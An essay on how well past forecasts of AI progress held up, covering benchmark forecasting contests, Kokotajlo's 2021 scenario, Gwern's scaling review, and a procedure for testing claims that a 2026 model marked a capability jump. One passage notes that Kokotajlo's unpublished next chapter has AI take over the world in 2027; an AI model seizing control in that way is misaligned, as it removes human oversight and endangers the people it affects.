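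This score does not distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. A researcher can test for this bias by finding the percentile of each true value in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of the true values fall below the 10th percentile, half fall below the 50th, and so on. If most true values fall above the 50th percentile, the forecasts were generally too low.

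Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder of AI safety research, applied both methods to a tournament it had commissioned from Metaculus. The tournament had 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

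The pooled questions showed no sign of bias, but this is limited evidence that the forecasts were unbiased, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The analysis used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of percentiles and an even one. With 69 questions, the gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If 60% of the true values had fallen above the median forecasts, that 10-point gap alone would not have been significant.

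The forecasts beat the flat distribution on about 70% of the questions. Their mean log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. If the logarithms are natural, the AI forecasts typically put twice the flat density on the true value, while forecasts across the site put almost nine times the flat density on it. But the lower average is poor evidence that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, because the scores also depend on how widely the question writers set the ranges. In the example above, widening the range from 100 points to 1,000 would raise the score of the same forecast from 1.4 to 3.7.

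Some of the questions were also weak measures of AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than train AI. Paper counts over six months may mostly reflect the timing of conference deadlines. The benchmark questions most directly test the claim that machine abilities jumped, and the forecasters were too cautious on them.

A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions had leaned the other way. It found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, according to Open Philanthropy. The two findings are compatible because a pooled result depends on the mix of questions. A set with many compute questions would tend to show that forecasts were too fast, while a set of benchmark questions would tend to show that they were too slow. The earlier analysis also came a year before some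 of the largest surprises on benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's contest

One of those surprises came in a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best results on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of math competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 had shown an apparently emergent ability.

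| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The actual result was 50.3%. A straight line between the last two forecasts reaches that score near the end of May 2025, so the result came nearly three years early.

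The result came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7% (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. One paper can multiply the record by seven, so the score for a single date depends heavily on luck. The comparison with the forecast for 2025 is more reliable because moving the deadline by a day hardly changes it.

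Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, and its regular users mostly forecast geopolitics. He thought these problems plausibly contributed to the misses but did not fully explain them. He had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, which used software without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

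Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, because he himself had found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high. For example, when he asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei for a forecast in 2021, Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei recalled this in his post announcing OpenAI's olympiad result, which is reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

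A base rate from earlier benchmarks might have helped the forecasters. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Few people had yet tried to build a model for MATH, so the low score in 2021 was weak evidence that the benchmark would stay hard. The LAMBADA precedent was a good reason to give a MATH score near 50% more than a tiny probability, though one precedent would not have justified making it the median forecast.

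In a workshop talk that December, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) again said that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. By then he had registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Forecasters therefore did not always underestimate progress on benchmarks, but those who did well in the second year had already seen Minerva's result.

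### AGI within three years, or at any moment

Other people expected far too much. In 2020 the blogger phylliidadev predicted on Facebook that AGI was one to three years away. In a 2023 review of the forecast, *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, the blogger explained that GPT-3 had seemed close to human performance with language, and that a model that surpassed people at predicting text might have general intelligence, because the task can involve reasoning and even academic research.

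By 2023, the blogger accepted that language models still fell short because they made things up and people could not correct them the way they can teach a colleague. A model that could in theory do 80–90% of a job was therefore still too unreliable to automate it. The forecast had also assumed major improvements in network design, but large language models still used slightly modified versions of GPT-2's. The blogger still believed that predicting the next word would be enough for work done on a computer, and thought the forecast had been wrong about the timing.

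The blogger made a new forecast of 2026 to 2038 by multiplying the old one by six, a joking rule for correcting software engineers' estimates. This is a poor way to revise a forecast, since the multiplier has nothing to do with AI. The original forecast can't be scored exactly because it included no probability. A 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2023 would earn a Brier score of 0.81, while a 60% chance would earn 0.36. Still, the blogger named a period and came back to check, which is more than most people do with such predictions.

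*9 months since GPT-3 revolution* (anhinga-anhinga, 2021), posted on 28 February 2021, cannot be scored because it calls True AI a possibility for 2021 but gives no probability for that year or any later one. The post calls GPT-3 a bigger qualitative jump than AlexNet and says that "'True AI' can emerge any moment". It argues that breakthroughs were arriving faster. AlexNet came more than 20 years after the invention of convolutional networks, the type of network it used, while GPT-3 came only three years after the invention of the transformer, the design behind it.

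No outcome could refute the claim that True AI was possible at any moment. If True AI had appeared in 2021, the author would have been right, and if it never appeared, it could still have been possible all along. The claim would be testable if it gave a yearly probability. At 10% a year, the chance of five years passing without True AI is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its absence would be very weak evidence against the forecast. At 50% a year, the chance is 3%, so its absence would be strong evidence. The author would also have to define True AI well enough for other people to recognise it.

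### Kokotajlo's scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead made a detailed forecast. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, tells a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. In his story, companies turn large language models into chatbots, excitement grows, and attention shifts from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before they answer. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

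He expected the real world to diverge from this story quickly. If 35 independent statements each had a 70% chance of being true, about 24 or 25 should come true, but the chance of all 35 coming true would be about 1 in 260,000. The individual statements are therefore a better test than the story as a whole.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (February 2025) selected and graded 35 of the forecast's predictions for its first three years.

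| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and mostly relied on intuition. He changed several grades after discussing them with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has also worked with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were hard to get wrong, such as the one that hype would be building in 2022.

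The best forecasts were much more specific. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released to the public in February 2024, used that amount. Kokotajlo was far closer than Jones or Huang, who both expected much larger models too soon.

Kokotajlo reviewed the whole story in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thought he had roughly predicted the steps from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. He also thought 2026 was the year of the AI assistant, as he had predicted. He had imagined companies creating agents by training language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research.

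He also overestimated some changes and underestimated others. He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which he now thinks was probably wrong, although he is unsure how much hidden propaganda there is. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, but he told Collier that the number was already in the billions.

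In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo had forecast American controls on chip exports to China for 2024 and an AI that could beat people at Diplomacy for 2025, but both arrived in late 2022. Alexander had worked with Kokotajlo on the new scenario that the post presented, so his praise is not an independent assessment.

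Whether Kokotajlo correctly predicted that training a leading model in 2023 would cost more than $100 million depends on which costs the grader includes, and even an independent grader would have to choose. Collier counted the prediction as correct. The estimates of $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra are far lower, but they leave out salaries and part of the price of the chips.

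Kokotajlo also left the boldest part of his forecast out of *What 2026 looks like*. He explained in a later note that AI takes over the world in 2027 in his unfinished draft of the next chapter. He worried that readers who expected slow progress had agreed with the published part without noticing where it was heading. His good record up to 2026 is some evidence that he understands how the technology develops, but his forecast of an AI takeover, which would matter most, has yet to be tested.

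### Gwern's review

In May 2020, Gwern argued that larger models would keep gaining new abilities. Two years after GPT-3, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) concluded that "the curves have not bent", citing new models from Google, DeepMind and Facebook, and whole areas of research that general-purpose models had made obsolete. His broad claim has held up well, but it had no dates or target scores, so we can infer little from its success about how fast he expected progress to be.

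In the review, Gwern also made forecasts for the following two years, and he later added comments on them in brackets. The verdicts here are his own, though the page links to a third-party evaluation from October 2024. He judges that he was largely right to predict that neural networks would take over the analysis of data in tables. He also expected the largest vision models to become resistant to images designed to fool them, and notes that this was still unproven in 2025. The Hypermind forecasters were too optimistic about the same ability.

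Gwern says his most important wrong prediction was that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. ChatGPT's popularity then frightened them into releasing their own chatbots. He says he does not feel bad about the error, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular an improved model with a more convenient interface would be. That may be fair, but his error shows that a forecaster could be right about scaling and still be badly wrong about when most people would encounter the results.

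### What people got wrong, and what they remember

Forecasters were most clearly too cautious about tests with fixed questions, including MATH, MMLU and the olympiad. They were most often too optimistic about things that need money, factories or dependable performance, such as training compute, chip supply and AI that can do most jobs. A single team can suddenly raise a benchmark record, as Google did with Minerva, but building a chip factory takes years. A model can also pass an exam and still make too many mistakes to work unsupervised.

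This pattern has exceptions. Benchmark scores for resistance to misleading images improved more slowly than forecasters expected. The number of people using chatbots grew faster than Kokotajlo expected, because a free product that runs in a browser can reach many people without new factories in each country. It would therefore be a mistake to move all benchmark forecasts earlier and all economic forecasts later.

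The pattern might also partly reflect which forecasts people remember. Suppose 100 people make bold forecasts and 20 are right. If people remember half of the correct forecasts but only one in twenty of the wrong ones, they will remember 10 successes and 4 failures. Bold forecasters would then seem to be right 71% of the time, although their true success rate was 20%.

Kokotajlo's scenario attracted graders and interviewers partly because so much of it came true. The prediction of AGI by 2023 is on record mainly because its author revisited it. Kokotajlo told Collier that people who had expected AGI by now were clearly outnumbered by those who had dismissed it as science fiction. He may be right, but his impression comes from the people he knows and the predictions he has heard about. That impression would leave out people who quietly dropped a forecast of AGI by 2023 and people who correctly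 expected little and never wrote it down.

The Metaculus tournament is less exposed to this problem because its questions were fixed before anyone knew the answers. But 42 of the 111 questions had no clear answer by June 2023, and some of them ran for more than six years. The missing results probably tend to come from the longer forecasts, so the tournament is better evidence about expectations for the next year or two than about the distant dates people disagree about most.

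## A procedure for testing a forecast of a jump

Many disputes about 2020 and 2021 depended on choices that nobody had made in advance, such as which past rate to extend or how many attempts to allow a model. Once people knew the result, they could choose whatever suited them. A forecaster who wants a fair test should write down seven things before the event.

### What to fix before the event

1. Name the main measure, its version and the organisation whose figures will count. VentureBeat called 2021 a breakthrough year on the strength of model launches, product news and funding rounds, which share no measure. The version matters because publishers revise their tests. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, changed the method behind its index, and Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší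 AI na světě*.
2. Fix the past rate of progress, its uncertainty and the scale for measuring it. Had someone done this for protein prediction early in 2020, nobody could have put AlphaFold 2 anywhere from eight months to 26 years ahead of trend.
3. State the smallest advance that will count as a jump, and a deadline. Jones wrote "months", and his readers had to guess how many.
4. Give the probability of that advance, and beside it the probability that it would happen if the old trend simply continued. The blog post that said True AI could emerge at any moment gave neither. If the two numbers are close, the forecaster is not really predicting a jump.
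5. Fix the test conditions, meaning the task set, the budget and the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and number of attempts. Codex's score on HumanEval more than doubled with 100 attempts per problem instead of one, so a vague forecast could have been right or wrong on the same day.
6. List every other measure that will count as evidence, and demand stronger evidence from each as the list grows. Thompson's calendar was a selection of highlights, so readers could not tell how many ordinary results he had left out.
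7. Say what to conclude if the result is ambiguous. Metaculus closed its first GPT-4 question as ambiguous, so the forecasters never received an official score.

The probability under the old trend depends on how far ahead the deadline is. If scores scatter around their trend with a standard deviation s, and the yearly rate is uncertain by u, the uncertainty of a forecast T years ahead is roughly

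√(s² + (u × T)²).

Suppose s is 3 points and u is 2 points a year. If the errors follow a bell curve, a score at least 7 points above the trend line would be surprising after one year, when it has about a 2.6% chance of occurring, but not after three years, when the chance is about 15%.

Testing more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the overall false-alarm rate the forecaster will accept by the number of measures. With ten measures and an overall rate of 5%, each measure must be tested at 0.5%. This correction is stricter than necessary because AI benchmarks tend to rise together.

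### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of a general break, meaning that most AI abilities have suddenly advanced or started to improve much faster. The reader then sees three results. The probabilities in this table, including the starting 5%, are invented.

| Result | Probability if there was a break | Probability if the trend continued | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a break afterwards |
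|---|---|---|---|---|
| A startling score on one benchmark | 60% | 15% | 4 | 17% |
| A broad index close to its old trend | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 5% |
| One specialised field ahead of its trend | 70% | 35% | 2 | 10% |

The reader starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the trend broke. The startling score is four times as likely if the trend broke as if it continued, so the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. That is a large increase for one result, but the trend still probably continued. The broad index then brings the odds back to 1 to 19.

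Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, under each hypothesis, one result does not make the others more likely. The same models usually produce all the results, so the combined evidence is often weaker than the product of the ratios.

The ratio of 4 is also valid only if the reader chose the benchmark before seeing the scores. If she picked the most surprising score from ten independent benchmarks, the chance of finding at least one score that surprising is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, under the old trend and almost 100% under a break. The ratio then falls to about 1.25, and her 5% probability of a break should rise only to about 6%.

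### Testing the claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, several people described it as a jump. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called it "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model.

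Kamradt was mainly talking about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark his foundation had launched in March. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who completed the same level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

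A forecaster could easily have specified in March that the measure would be the best official score on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness. "Semi-private" means that the foundation does not publish the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports leading scores only on non-public tasks to reduce the risk that developers have tuned a system to the tasks or that the tasks have leaked into its training data.

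The past rate is much harder to determine. The best score at launch was 0.50%, with no earlier scores on the same set of games. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The record had not moved, so the past rate was zero, and the formula for years ahead of trend would have required dividing by zero. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In March, a forecaster could only have borrowed a rate from other benchmarks. The best scores on LAMBADA and MATH had each climbed from about 7% to about 50% within a year, so a fast rise from near zero was quite conceivable.

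The scores available by late July gave at least a crude rate, a rise from 0.50% to 30.16% in about four months. How Astra compares with that rate depends on the scale. The log-odds scale, ln(score / (100% − score)), stretches the ends of the range, where each percentage point is usually harder to gain.

| Scale | Rate, March to July | Expected on 3 September | Astra, standard harness | Lead over trend |
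|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7.4 a month | 40% | 62.7% | 3.0 months |
| Log-odds | 1.11 a month | 66% | 62.7% | 4 days behind |

Astra was well ahead of the trend in percentage points but almost exactly on it in log-odds. Two scores are too few to show which scale fits better, or to give a range of error for either forecast. A forecaster in late July would have had the same trouble estimating the probability of a score above 60% by the end of September, because the percentage-point line reaches 47% by then and the log-odds line reaches 84%.

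The benchmark also limits how large a jump can be observed. To be a full year ahead on 3 September, Astra would have needed a score of 129% if progress is measured in percentage points, and more than 99.99% if it is measured in log-odds. A threshold of three months is more practical. Astra barely reaches it in percentage points and misses it in log-odds. Without a rule about scales, each side could choose the one that favours it and claim to have won. If the forecaster had written beforehand that a jump must appear on both scales, ARC-AGI-3 would not have shown one.

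### What the 99.9% score adds

On launch day, many people quoted a different score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

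OpenAI had shown in July how much such settings matter. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the log-odds scale, that gain equals more than five weeks of progress at the rate from March to July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standardised set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. There was also a dispute over whether the official set-up used an older interface that put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage against Claude.

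Both set-ups answer reasonable questions, but all the scores in a trend must come from the same one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. Making the same mistake in the calculation above, by using 99.9% as the score after Opus 5's, would make Astra appear 5.6 months ahead on the log-odds scale instead of four days behind.

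The strongest case for a jump compares Astra's 99.9% with the 38.3% that Sol scored under similar settings. Sol's score came from the public games, and Sol did worse on the semi-private ones with the standard harness, so the real gap may be wider. But with only one earlier score, nobody can calculate the past rate of progress or say how many months of progress the gap represents.

Other test conditions varied too:

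- Astra's standard score ran from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at "high" effort because it had little time. Astra scored 54.8% at the setting of that name, though two companies may mean different things by it.
- Astra's best standard run cost $26,098. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* displays only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and none of Astra's twelve listed runs was that cheap. A forecast about "the top score on the leaderboard" could have ended in an argument over whether Astra counted.
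- When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it adopted a new prompt that explicitly invites a model to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to its statement, reposted in Hacker News' *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Part of the later rise could therefore come from the prompt, much as firms' reported AI use rose when the Census Bureau changed its question.
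- A system with a custom harness had already scored 63.1% on the public games on 18 May, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records. A forecast of "60% on ARC-AGI-3" that named neither harness nor task set would have come true more than three months before Astra.

The series also has gaps. Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result when Astra came out. If ARC Prize had tested Fable 5 and it had beaten Opus 5, Astra's step would have been smaller.

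### Checking the claim on other measures

A general jump should also show up on a broad measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch calculated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend predicted about 166 for September 2026. Astra scored 167, less than three weeks ahead of the trend. A large advance in a few abilities might not show up in the index, but this result is strong evidence against a sudden advance in most abilities.

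In cybersecurity, by contrast, some evidence supports a claim of faster progress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that results on its cyber tasks were above their earlier trend. The report came out before Astra, so it cannot show that Astra was a jump. In OpenAI's own tests, as Willison listed them, Astra scored 42.4% on the ExploitGym benchmark, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but two scores from the developer are not enough to establish a trend.

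Artificial Analysis's revised index is too new to supply a past rate, but comparing Astra's score with its rivals' shows that Astra did not keep a clear lead for long. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives 57 for Astra, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 for Google's model. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

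Rivals also caught up quickly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in early November, and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. These look like Provider Adapter scores, so they should not be added to the standard series. Google came close to Astra in less than six weeks, which suggests that several companies were making similar progress. Many smaller or cheaper models tested that autumn, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored below 6%.

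The evidence supports only the narrow claim that, between spring and September 2026, the best models went from failing at almost all of these unfamiliar games to playing many of them efficiently. Most of that rise, measured in log-odds, came before Astra, so Opus 5 is a better candidate for any break on this benchmark. Because of the missing history, we can't tell whether even Opus 5's gain was a discontinuity. The claim that AI in general jumped with Astra fails on Epoch's index. The Institute's results are a reason to test separately for a change of trend in cybersecurity. Nobody can check Brockman's claim about AGI without a definition and a test. ARC Prize also called Astra a "step-function change", but explicitly declined to call it AGI.

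### Jumps on measures nobody thought to track

A forecaster can only commit to measures that somebody has already thought of. Gwern's main point about GPT-3 was that the usual tests did not properly measure its ability to learn from a prompt, and few people in 2019 would have thought to include that ability in a forecast. HumanEval was released with Codex, so no outsider could have registered a forecast of Codex's score on it. A strict version of the procedure might therefore have missed an important advance of a new kind.

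Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize expected that models would still need more actions than people even after they could solve the games. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, instead used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize could detect this only because it had decided to count actions as well as completed games.

A surprising ability should start a new test. Researchers who notice one can have tasks written to measure it, then run older models on them to recover the missing trend, as Gwern proposed for GPT-3. People who have not seen the new model's successes should write the tasks, because those who have will tend to choose tasks it does well. Researchers can then test the next model, whose results did not inspire the tasks. A forecaster can also plan for surprises by reserving part of her false-alarm allowance. For example, she might divide 4% among the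 measures on her list and keep 1% for measures that people invent later.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because confirmation takes time and old models are hard to retest, as METR and ARC Prize both found. Someone deciding on safety precautions may have to act before the next model arrives. In the invented example, the chance of a break was 17% after one startling score. That is too low to announce a break but could easily justify a modest precaution.
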